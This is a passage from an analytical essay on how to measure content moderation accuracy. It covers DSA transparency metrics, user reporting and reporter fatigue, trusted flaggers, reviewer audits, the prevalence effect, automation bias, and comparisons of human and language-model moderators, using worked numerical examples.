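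His example is nudity on Meta's platforms, where actions against it roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users might have posted more nudity, the software might have found more of it, or the software might have begun to remove innocent pictures. The number of appeals stayed level while successful ones more than doubled. This suggests at least some extra wrongful removals, but we can't tell how many from successful appeals alone.

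Davy traces the choice of metrics to the Commission's public consultation in 2020. In its questionnaire, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the list closely resembles what the DSA now requires. If he is right, the law requires numbers that companies were already willing to publish. He also objects that the DSA fixes the metrics in the legislation itself, because this makes a bad definition hard to revise.

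In 2019, before the DSA existed, a group of experts that Facebook had commissioned called on it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. According to Davy, the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics, although it used them internally.

Ambiguous posts make error rates harder to measure, but a platform can publish how many there are. Suppose auditors check 1,000 removals and find 880 clear violations, 40 clear mistakes and 80 posts on which trained people disagree. Precision is then between 88% and 96%, depending on how the disputed posts are counted. That range is usable, and publishing it is more honest than publishing either end alone. Disputed posts make recall more uncertain than precision, because even a tiny share of the posts left up is large compared with the number of clear misses. In the million-post example, if one in 1,000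 of the posts left up were disputable in addition to the 1,095 misses, recall would be anywhere from 48% to 63.5%. Facebook's objection is therefore a reason to doubt a single exact figure for recall, but it doesn't justify publishing none. The company's own figures of 0.96 and 0.52 in the DSA report show that it can produce both measures.

The template already meets more of Davy's demands than his article acknowledges. He writes that the DSA's one requirement of this kind, the "indicators of accuracy", has so far yielded essentially meaningless information, and that the act prescribing the format did not touch on the definitions of metrics. This is narrowly true, because the act defines neither precision nor recall, but it does require platforms to report both. It also requires a measure of exposure, such as prevalence, the percentage of views that go to illegal or prohibited content. Where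 applicable, platforms must estimate how many views such content receives before they act on it.

The main remaining gap is the errors made by human reviewers. In the million-post example, reviewers made 155 of the 215 wrongful removals, and the compulsory figures would cover only the 60 made by software. A platform could send its hardest decisions to people and report excellent precision for the decisions left to software. For the largest platforms, Davy proposes pressing for evaluation metrics through other parts of the DSA, including the platforms' yearly risk assessments and approved researchers' legal access to internal data. These platforms must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year, but Davy finds little in the first audit reports about how to measure effectiveness.

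The European Commission promotes the new format as a way to compare platforms, and its example in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) is the volume of decisions in areas such as scams or cyber violence. Even volumes are unreliable. LinkedIn reported taking 4.01 million actions on its own initiative but filed only 0.15 million in the Commission's database. Comparing accuracy would require much less than a new law. If each platform published the four counts behind its figures (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and described how it drew the sample, most of the inference above would be unnecessary.

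### A checklist for any published rate

1. Write the rate as a fraction. If posts that nobody removed are missing from the denominator, it isn't the recall of the platform.
2. Work out how common violations were in the tested set, and what a program that removed everything, or nothing, would have scored on it.
3. Find out who decided which removals were right: random relabelling by people who didn't know the first decision, or the outcome of appeals.
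4. Check which actions count. Spam, fake accounts and ads can each dominate a total.
5. Check whether the rate covers the software alone or human decisions too.
6. Look for the sample size and a confidence interval, and for the share of cases on which labellers disagreed.
7. Before comparing two periods, look for changes in the method, the categories or the policy.
8. Test whether the platform's figures are consistent with one another and with its published counts.

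## User reports and reporter fatigue

The accuracy figures that the DSA requires cover only software, but platforms often learn from user reports what their software missed. In the million-post example, 960 of the 1,095 missed posts never reached a human reviewer. A user report can bring such a post into the review queue even if no classifier recognises it. Reports help most with new slang, abuse that depends on who is talking to whom, and private messages. On Bluesky, the labels that people apply depend largely on user reports.

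*Children's online experiences research report* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a typical case. An 11-year-old girl was chatting on Snapchat with someone a friend knew. The conversation was ordinary at first, but then he kept asking her for nude pictures. She blocked him and told her mother, who phoned the police. The girl doesn't mention anyone reporting him to Snapchat, and without a report the company may never have learned what happened.

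Some platforms have made such reports hard to send. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that he knew of no way for a minor on Instagram to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

### What reports cost

About half of the reports on Wykop.pl concern posts that break no rule. At Facebook before 2015, the share was well over 90%, according to Bejar. To see how such reports affect a pipeline, suppose that users in the million-post example report 96 of the 960 unflagged violations, along with some innocent posts, and that reviewers make the same share of mistakes as before.

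| | No extra reports | Half the reports are right | One report in ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra posts to review | 0 | 192 | 960 |
| Recall | 63.5% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Wrongful removals | 215 | 220 | 258 |
| Precision | 89.9% | 90.0% | 88.5% |

If the extra reports are as precise as Wykop.pl's, reviewing them finds more violations per post than reviewing the existing queue, where only 22.5% of posts break the rules. If their precision matches the old Facebook rate, the same gain in recall takes five times as much reviewing and causes 43 more wrongful removals.

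A report that is wrong under the rules may still describe a real bad experience. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, Bejar's team saw nothing harmful in the content. In an October 2021 email, published in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023), Bejar wrote that someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her but, he wrote, was far from breaking Instagram's policy. A report of it would count as a mistake in a precision figure.

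Duplicate reports can make precision per report very different from precision per post. If 1,000 people report one harmless post, another 100 people each report a different post, and half of those 100 reports are correct, precision is 4.5% per report and 49.5% per post. The per-post figure describes users' judgment better, while the per-report figure is closer to the reviewers' workload if the platform doesn't merge duplicates.

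Organised groups can also use reports to silence people. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) includes an interview with an organisation that helps the owners of credible accounts recover them after others have turned the reporting tools against them. A queue that ranks posts by the number of reports would make such campaigns more effective. The DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded reports and then to stop processing their reports for a time, taking intention into account where possible. This rule does little to stop a campaign in which a thousand people each send one report.

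### How many people report

In an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar wrote that 51% of Instagram users surveyed said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of the reports led to its removal. At these rates, out of a million users, 510,000 would have had such an experience, 5,100 would have reported it and 102 would have seen the content removed.

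Much of what upset people broke no rule, so that final share, 0.02%, isn't Instagram's recall. Bejar wrote that the company didn't know how much of it did break a rule. The 2% doesn't show that reviewers were careless either, because it could be the correct rate if nearly all the reported posts were within the rules.

Some of the survey's other figures need a different denominator. The email put the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted advances that week at 24.4%, but the corrected figure was 13%. The survey asked for details only from people who said they had had a bad experience, so the 24.4% was a share of that group, not of all users that age.

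British surveys found higher rates of reporting. Ofcom found that in late 2025, 12% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen harmful content in the previous four weeks used a reporting tool. Among users in general, two in ten said they had reported the last potentially harmful item they saw, according to Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content*. The online safety organisation Internet Matters found that 36% of children who had experienced harm online said they had reported it to the platform.

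These percentages measure different things because the surveys define harm differently. They also don't show what share of harmful posts gets reported, because the surveys count people rather than posts. A child who saw ten harmful posts and reported one can truthfully answer that she reported, although the other nine went unreported.

### Effort

The best evidence that effort deters people from reporting comes from a randomised trial by Ofcom. Adults browsed six clips on a mock video platform, half of them potentially harmful. One group had the report option behind a three-dot menu, as on many real platforms, and 2% reported something. A visible flag on the main bar raised this to 6%. A third group had the flag and also saw a prompt to report each time they disliked or commented on a clip, and 22% reported something. Accuracy didn't fall, so the additional reports weren't simply complaints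 about neutral clips.

Participants were randomly assigned to the designs, so the design caused the difference. The size of the effect on a real platform is less certain. Participants may have reported because they knew they were in a study, and people who see a prompt every day may learn to ignore it. Even if reports stayed equally accurate, reviewers would have many more mistaken reports to read if eleven times as many people reported.

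People also report more when they see reporting as their job. *The Digital Services Act and the psychology of social media content reporting* (Ortolani, Vahed and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 social media users in the EU judged images presented as posts. Participants told to act as "user content moderators" reported significantly more than those told to respond as they normally would. The images showed things like bullying and animal abuse, but probably none was illegal. Such extra reports could help a platform enforce its own rules, but they would be errors if submitted as reports of illegal content.

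A longer reporting form can work better than a short one. At Facebook, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions in the original version of a tool for reporting bullying and harassment. Bejar's team then rewrote the tool in language tested with teenagers and offered help that fitted their answers. The new version had more steps, but 82% completed the questions. This comparison over time had no control group, so other changes may have contributed, but it suggests that people will answer several questions if the questions match what happened to them.

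Forms for reporting illegal content often fail that test. In 12 interviews for *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025) showed regulators and professional reporters the forms on Facebook and TikTok. Users had to choose whether to report content under the platform's rules or the law, pick a legal category and explain why the content was illegal. Some interviewees said that reporting under the platform's own rules was easier, and that warnings about legal consequences could put people off.

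Platforms have a reason to prefer reports under their own rules, because a sufficiently clear notice of illegal content can give them "actual knowledge" of it and make them liable if they don't act. It is harder to establish whether that motive shaped the forms. In a workshop described in *Prototyping Compliance* (Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam, 2025), nine designers tried a form modelled on Facebook's and found the option buried, the categories unclear and the language too legal. Neither study observed ordinary users, so they identify likely obstacles but don't show how many reports each one prevents.

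The European Commission has raised similar objections. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had failed to give users a simple way to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's summary, the Commission cited unnecessary steps, additional demands on users and deceptive design. Meta said it had changed its reporting options since the DSA came into force and was confident that they met the requirements (The Irish Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*). A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

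Other platforms have this problem as well as Meta. In March 2026 the German consumer federation vzbv reported shortcomings on all ten platforms it had examined, including TikTok, YouTube and Amazon, according to MLex (2026). It found technical barriers, manipulative design and channels that were often hard to reach.

Software could do some of the legal work of reporting illegal posts. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report posts from a mock feed in which two posts were illegal under German criminal law. Some people had no help, some saw one legal provision suggested by AI with a short reason, and others saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other for each person it assisted.

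When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion saved time when it was right, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote, and sometimes made them worse than reasons written without help. The experiment measured the quality of reports, so it can't show whether such help would lead more people to submit them.

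### No visible result

Reporter fatigue is the decline in people's willingness to report after their earlier reports took effort and brought no visible result. A 14-year-old boy told Ofcom that content a friend had reported on TikTok was still appearing days later, and that "there's no point reporting stuff". In a UK survey described in Oliver Wyman's *Insights into the video sharing platform sector*, most users took little or no action against harmful content, and a key reason was doubt that it would make a difference.

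Such answers may exaggerate the effect, even when they are sincere. "It wouldn't help" is also a convenient excuse for scrolling past. Among the children in Ofcom's survey, the most common reason given for not reporting was not knowing how (27%), although 87% of all 11- to 17-year-olds had heard of reporting tools.

Ortolani and colleagues found that participants who distrusted social media platforms reported fewer images than those who trusted them, which fits the fatigue explanation. Of the participants, 69% distrusted Facebook and 58% distrusted Instagram. Ignored reports could have caused the distrust, but so could news coverage, and people who distrust platforms may differ in other ways that make them report less.

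Ofcom's two surveys in 2025 offer a weak test of whether acknowledging children's reports leads more children to report. Between spring and late autumn, the share of child reporters who heard that the service would look into their report rose from 13% to 27%. Reporting hardly changed, with 116 of 896 children reporting in the first survey and 119 of 852 in the second. But the share of reporters who said the content had been taken down fell from 41% to 27%, according to the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*. With so few reporters, the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percentage points.

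None of these studies randomized what people were told after reporting, or followed the same people to see whether they stopped reporting. A platform could do both cheaply by telling a random half of reporters what happened to the post and why, then comparing how often the two groups report over the next three months and how often their reports are correct. If 20% of people normally report again in that time, about 6,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%.

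### Fear of exposure

The DSA's rules ask people who report illegal content for their name and email address. Several experts interviewed by Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin thought this would deter some people from reporting. One lawyer described the risk that the perpetrator's lawyer would summon the person who filed the report to court.

The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the other two because it consists of professional opinion about what users fear, with no count of those who stayed silent. Fear probably doesn't suppress all reports equally. Someone reporting a former partner's threats may have much more to lose than someone reporting a fake shop, so a platform could receive plenty of reports overall but few about its most dangerous users. A trial could show randomly chosen users a clear statement of who will see the reporter's name, without changing who actually sees it.

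### Fewer reports, more harm

Suppose users of a platform see rule-breaking posts 100,000 times in a year and report them 12% of the time. The next year there is more abuse, but users have grown tired of reporting and also send fewer mistaken reports.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with rule-breaking posts | 100,000 | 120,000 | +20% |
| Share reported | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
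| Correct reports | 12,000 | 9,600 | −20% |
| Mistaken reports | 12,000 | 8,000 | −33% |
| All reports | 24,000 | 17,600 | −27% |
| Precision of reports | 50% | 54.5% | +4.5 points |

The platform could truthfully announce that complaints had fallen by more than a quarter and that their quality had improved, even though harm had risen by a fifth. With fewer reports, the platform would also confirm fewer misses, so the upper bound on recall calculated from those misses would rise.

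To correct for this, the platform needs to know how often people report what they see:

encounters = reports × precision of reports / share of encounters reported

In the second year that gives 17,600 × 0.545 / 0.08, or about 120,000 encounters. The share of encounters that users report has to come from a survey, and small surveys aren't precise enough. If 12% of 850 randomly chosen encounters led to a report, the 95% interval would be about 10% to 14%. For the first year, that would put encounters between about 85,000 and 122,000, a range too wide to show that they increased. Random sampling of what people view avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on users' willingness to report.

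### Trusted flaggers

Under the DSA, national regulators accredit organisations with expertise in a particular field of illegal content as trusted flaggers, and platforms must give their reports priority. A regulator can suspend or withdraw the status if an organisation's reports are inaccurate or poorly supported.

These conditions should make trusted flaggers more precise than ordinary users, but there is little evidence of how much. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed seven of the 46 organisations that were accredited when recruitment for the study began. One described "a very high success rate", but it reports intellectual property infringements, which it called more black and white than political content. That rate also measures how often platforms agreed with the reports, which can differ from how often the reports were correct. Another organisation said platforms had rejected its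 reports of posts it was certain were illegal, because the posts didn't violate their terms of service. A platform might also accept a mistaken report because it trusts the flagger.

A fair test would compare reports from trusted flaggers and other users about the same kind of content in the same language, and have experts judge them without knowing who sent them. With 500 reports from each group, a difference between 80% and 70% precision would have a margin of error of about five points. Without matching, the difference would mostly reflect what each group reports, because counterfeit handbags are easier to judge than hate speech.

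Outsiders can't rely on the Commission's public database for an accurate record of user reports. One organisation had sent dozens of reports but thought perhaps fewer than ten appeared there. Others suspected that platforms had recorded their reports of illegal content as breaches of the terms of service.

Even very precise flaggers add little recall if they can't send many reports. One organisation spent more than 200 hours getting accredited as a trusted flagger, and the status brings no funding. According to one interviewee, Meta accepts 20 web addresses at a time from trusted flaggers. Another described a platform that allows ten, through a link that expires after an hour. Several organisations run small moderation pipelines of their own, using software to find suspicious content and people to check it, and nobody measures how much these pipelines miss.

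### Reports that police can't use

A correct report can still be useless to the person who receives it. Online platforms send suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, examined why many people thought the system was falling short. The study drew on interviews with 66 people from police forces, NCMEC, platforms and elsewhere, according to Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*.

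The tipline leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders, but police couldn't accurately judge which reports to investigate first, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. HSToday's *Stanford Report Calls for Overhaul of Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recounts that the number of reports often overwhelmed police and that many lacked the detail needed to act. Some reports were false alarms, and others concerned widely shared memes, which the researchers wanted platforms to label separately from material that deserved closer investigation. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, described several key improvements in the months that followed.

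The distinction between false and unusable reports still matters for anyone who reads police statistics. Take an invented batch of 1,000 reports:

| What the report contains | Reports | Correct? | Worth investigating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No illegal material | 100 | No | No |
| An illegal meme that thousands have shared | 250 | Yes | Rarely |
| Illegal material, but nothing to identify the sender | 350 | Yes | Not without more detail |
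| Illegal material and enough detail to act | 300 | Yes | Yes |

These reports have a precision of 90%, but police can make good use of only 30% of them. If a police force announced that 70% of reports had produced no results, a reader might mistakenly conclude that the platforms' software was wrong 70% of the time.

A stricter threshold, or human review of each item before the platform sends it, would reduce the 100 false reports, though a stricter threshold might also lose some of the 300 useful ones. Neither would add a missing account name or upload time to the 350 incomplete reports. To complete those, the platform has to send more of the information it already holds.

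Labels would help even if the reports stayed the same. Suppose the police have time to investigate 200 of the 1,000 reports. If they can't tell the reports apart and choose at random, they will reach about 60 of the 300 they could act on. If accurate labels let them set aside the other 700, they will be able to act on all 200 they investigate.

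## Measuring the accuracy of human reviewers

In the million-post example, reviewers remove 85% of the violating posts they see and 5% of the innocent ones. A real platform has to measure those two percentages, and it can't work out either one from the usual quality score for reviewers.

### Agreement with an auditor

Employers commonly score reviewers by audit. An auditor, often a more senior reviewer, judges a sample of the reviewer's cases again, and the score is the percentage on which the two agree. The employer then compares the score with a target, such as 95%.

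That score equals the reviewer's accuracy only if the auditor is always right. If both are right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of posts (0.95² + 0.05²), so the reviewer scores well below the target. If the auditor sees the first decision and tends to accept it, or misreads a rule in the same way as the reviewer, the score is too high.

Even a perfect auditor can't rescue the score when violations are rare. The table compares three invented reviewers on two queues.

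| Reviewer | Violations removed | Innocent posts removed | Score if 2% of posts violate | Score if 22.5% violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 77.5% |
| As in the million-post example | 85% | 5% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Very careful | 95% | 3% | 97.0% | 96.6% |

On the first queue, the reviewer who approves everything gets the best score, and the reviewer from the million-post example misses the 95% target. The latter's score rises two points when they move from the queue with more violations to the one with fewer, even though their skill has not changed. If an employer uses this score to rank staff who work on different queues, the ranking will partly reflect which queue each person worked on.

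Small audits make this problem worse. A random sample of 100 decisions from the first queue contains two violations on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. From such a sample, the employer learns a fair amount about how the reviewer treats posts that break no rules, but almost nothing about how often the reviewer misses violations.

### Finding the misses

The first step in fixing this is to report sensitivity (the share of violating posts removed) and specificity (the share of innocent posts left up) separately. If an employer insists on one number, the average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is harder to game, because someone who approves everything scores 50% however many violations the queue contains. Like accuracy, though, it combines missed violations and wrongful removals into one figure.

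Estimating a reviewer's sensitivity to within 10 points, if it is about 85%, takes 49 violating posts. Only 2% of posts in the first queue are violations, so a random audit would need about 2,450 decisions per reviewer to find that many. The employer can instead slip seeded items, which are posts with known answers, into the queue. A reviewer who judges 8,000 posts a month would barely notice 49 more, and the share of violations would rise only to 2.6%.

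Seeding the review queue with violations that reviewers have already caught overestimates their sensitivity, because it leaves out the kinds they tend to miss. Violations that reviewers missed, but that were later found through random prevalence samples or user reports, make better seeds. Each seed also needs its original thread and account history, and a plausible date.

Blind double review needs no seeds. Two people judge the same posts without seeing each other's decisions, and an expert checks every post that either of them removed. Suppose the expert confirms 80 of the first reviewer's finds and 75 of the second's, and that 60 posts are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 60 of the second's 75, a sensitivity of 80%, and the second caught 60 of the first's 80, or 75%. The estimated number of violations is

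80 × 75 / 60 = 100

Together the two reviewers found 95 posts, so about five got past both. Ecologists use the same method, called mark and recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers miss posts independently. If both overlook the same coded slur, posts containing it appear on neither list, and the method overestimates both reviewers' sensitivity.

### When targets are rare

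People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of images that contained a target. With targets in half the images, people missed 7% of them. With targets in 1% of the images, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is called the prevalence effect, and it occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

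Researchers have since found the prevalence effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions. The most useful replication for an employer took place in a working clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. That raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where the share of cancers was 50%.

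The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% versus 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Besides prevalence, the settings differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the cases seemed to be real patients.

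Signal detection theory offers a way to describe the change. It separates d′, the ability to tell targets from everything else, from c, the reluctance to report one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The mammography figures give a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16 in the clinic, and a d′ of 1.79 and a c of −0.28 in the laboratory. On these figures, the radiologists in the clinic were more reluctant to report a cancer and also somewhat worse at telling cancers apart from harmless cases. Evans and colleagues describe the effect of prevalence as mainly a change in reluctance to report. An employer who tests new moderators on a set that is half violations should expect a similar gap between their test results and their performance at work.

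Classifiers give moderators some protection against missing violations, because they raise the share of violations from 0.3% of all posts in the million-post example to 22.5% of the queue. But particular kinds of violation can still be very rare in the queue. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Most players were presumably amateurs, and some may not have learned what the rarest items looked like. Moderators may similarly miss one coded threat among thousands of insults.

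*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* didn't find the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. Some misses also happen because people get used to pressing "no target" and press it too fast, and an undo button would let them correct some of these.

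### Test images at airports

Airports seed screeners' routine work with test images. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

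The researchers found an average hit rate of 88% at the airport they studied. To find out how convincing the projected images were, they had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

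Flawed images can inflate the hit rate. If screeners spotted every unrealistic image, they would have caught only 82% of the realistic ones ((0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66). Worse, screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Seeded posts on a platform could fail in the same way if, for example, they all came from accounts with no followers.

Seeding may also reduce misses. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a study of newly trained airport screeners in which a run of images with many banned objects improved detection, and the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of laboratory experiments that tested seven ways to reduce misses. Only such bursts of frequent targets, combined with feedback, raised detection, and they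 also raised false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the work. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the original 250, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. The researchers concluded that the extra targets improve detection by making that kind of target seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

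Seeding therefore takes many more posts to improve reviewers than to measure them. The students' extra displays raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% on a queue where 2% of posts violate, the reviewer with 8,000 posts a month would need about 2,450 seeded ones, nearly a quarter of all the posts they would then review. Many of the seeded posts would be disturbing, and the benefit might not extend to new kinds of violation. Fewer seeded posts may also help, but these results don't establish how much.

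Adding a second reviewer is an alternative to inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. However, Becker and colleagues note that experiments have had conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect.

### Does this happen to moderators?

Few studies have directly tested the prevalence effect in content moderation. Most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures for objects, while a moderator often has to decide whether a sentence in plain view is hateful. Rarity may even have the opposite effect on such judgments. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the prevalence effect with a tendency to widen a category as its members become rarer. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues (2018),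 people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple dots blue. A moderator who rarely sees real hate speech might therefore start to remove rude jokes. Sensitivity and specificity would show which of the two effects is occurring, but an agreement score would not.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* describes an experiment that could be adapted to test whether reviewers' accuracy depends on how common violations are. Participants learned guidelines modelled on Facebook's, judged whether images broke them and picked the relevant policy. Working moderators tended to agree that the procedure resembled their own. The study was about the harm such images do to moderators, but researchers could use the same procedure and give one group a set with 50% violations and another a set with 2%. The drawback is that each person in the second group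 would have to judge 1,000 images to see 20 violations.

Employers could test their own moderators. For *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) worked with a global moderation company and 199 of its moderators. Exposure to false claims during the work made the moderators more likely to believe them later. Long experience with misinformation can therefore damage judgment as well as improve it, which matters when an employer uses its most experienced moderators as the standard for judging others.

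### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's classification when one would have judged differently without it. In a moderation queue, it mostly causes wrongful removals, because the classifier has already marked every post it sent there as suspicious.

Suppose the reviewers in the million-post example see a label reading "likely violation" and follow it on one post in ten, judging the other nine as before. Their sensitivity rises from 85% to 86.5%, so they remove about 14 more violating posts. The share of innocent posts they remove rises from 5% to 14.5%, so wrongful removals increase from 155 to about 450. Precision in the queue falls from 83% to 63%. If the platform treats the reviewers' decisions as the reference labels, its classifier will seem to have improved.

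Experiments that compare people with and without a machine's advice show that the result depends heavily on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which is close to spam moderation.

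| Task | People alone | AI alone | People who saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, people would have got the same 69% accuracy by following the AI on a random 78% of cases and their own judgment on the rest. Random mixing can't produce the 90% accuracy on the birds, which is higher than either people or the AI achieved alone, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong.

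Vaccaro and colleagues compared people, AI and the two combined across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

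Results varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems tested are now far behind current ones. As models improve, AI alone will outperform people alone on more moderation tasks, and on those tasks a person who can overrule every decision may lower accuracy. A person may still be useful there, because these experiments count all mistakes equally, while a platform may want a person to stop a few serious ones. People can also work with AI in other ways, but in over 95% of the systems they made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

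A platform can measure automation bias in its own queue by hiding the classifier's verdict on a random share of posts, then comparing reviewers' error rates with and without the verdict on posts the classifier got wrong. If reviewers wrongly remove 5% of innocent flagged posts when they can't see the verdict and 15% when they can, seeing the verdict causes the extra ten percentage points. Showing reviewers arguments on both sides, as in the earlier experiment with people who report illegal posts, might reduce the bias, but each post would take longer to read.

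### People against language models

The case for giving a person the last word depends partly on how well language models moderate alone. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from material advertisers want to avoid. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand safety company. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

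The study summarised performance with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

All six models wrongly marked a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two mistook a lawn-care company's "grass dealer" for a drug dealer. The models also caught a clip of the fictional serial killer Dexter that belonged in the category for death and injury and that a reviewer had missed.

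The reviewers in the study labelled the videos, and a senior colleague checked a sample and corrected mistakes, such as the one on the Dexter clip. The reviewers' score of 0.98 therefore measures their agreement with that colleague. The models were scored against the reviewers' labels, so a model lost a point for a right answer wherever a reviewer's mistake had gone uncorrected.

The mix of videos also affects the comparison. About 55% of them were in a risky category, far more than on a real feed. Based on the published scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, and the reviewers about 2%. Precision on the test set was 0.84 for the model and 0.98 for the reviewers. If only 2% of videos were risky, about half of the reviewers' flags would be right, but only 8% of the model's. This calculation assumes that people would still catch 97% of risky videos when those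 are rare, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful. A model that judges each video separately isn't influenced by the harmless videos that came before it.

### Meta's tests

Meta has since reported results in which AI does better than people. By June 2026, it said AI was doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). It planned to raise that share above 90% for some formats by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, citing the Financial Times).

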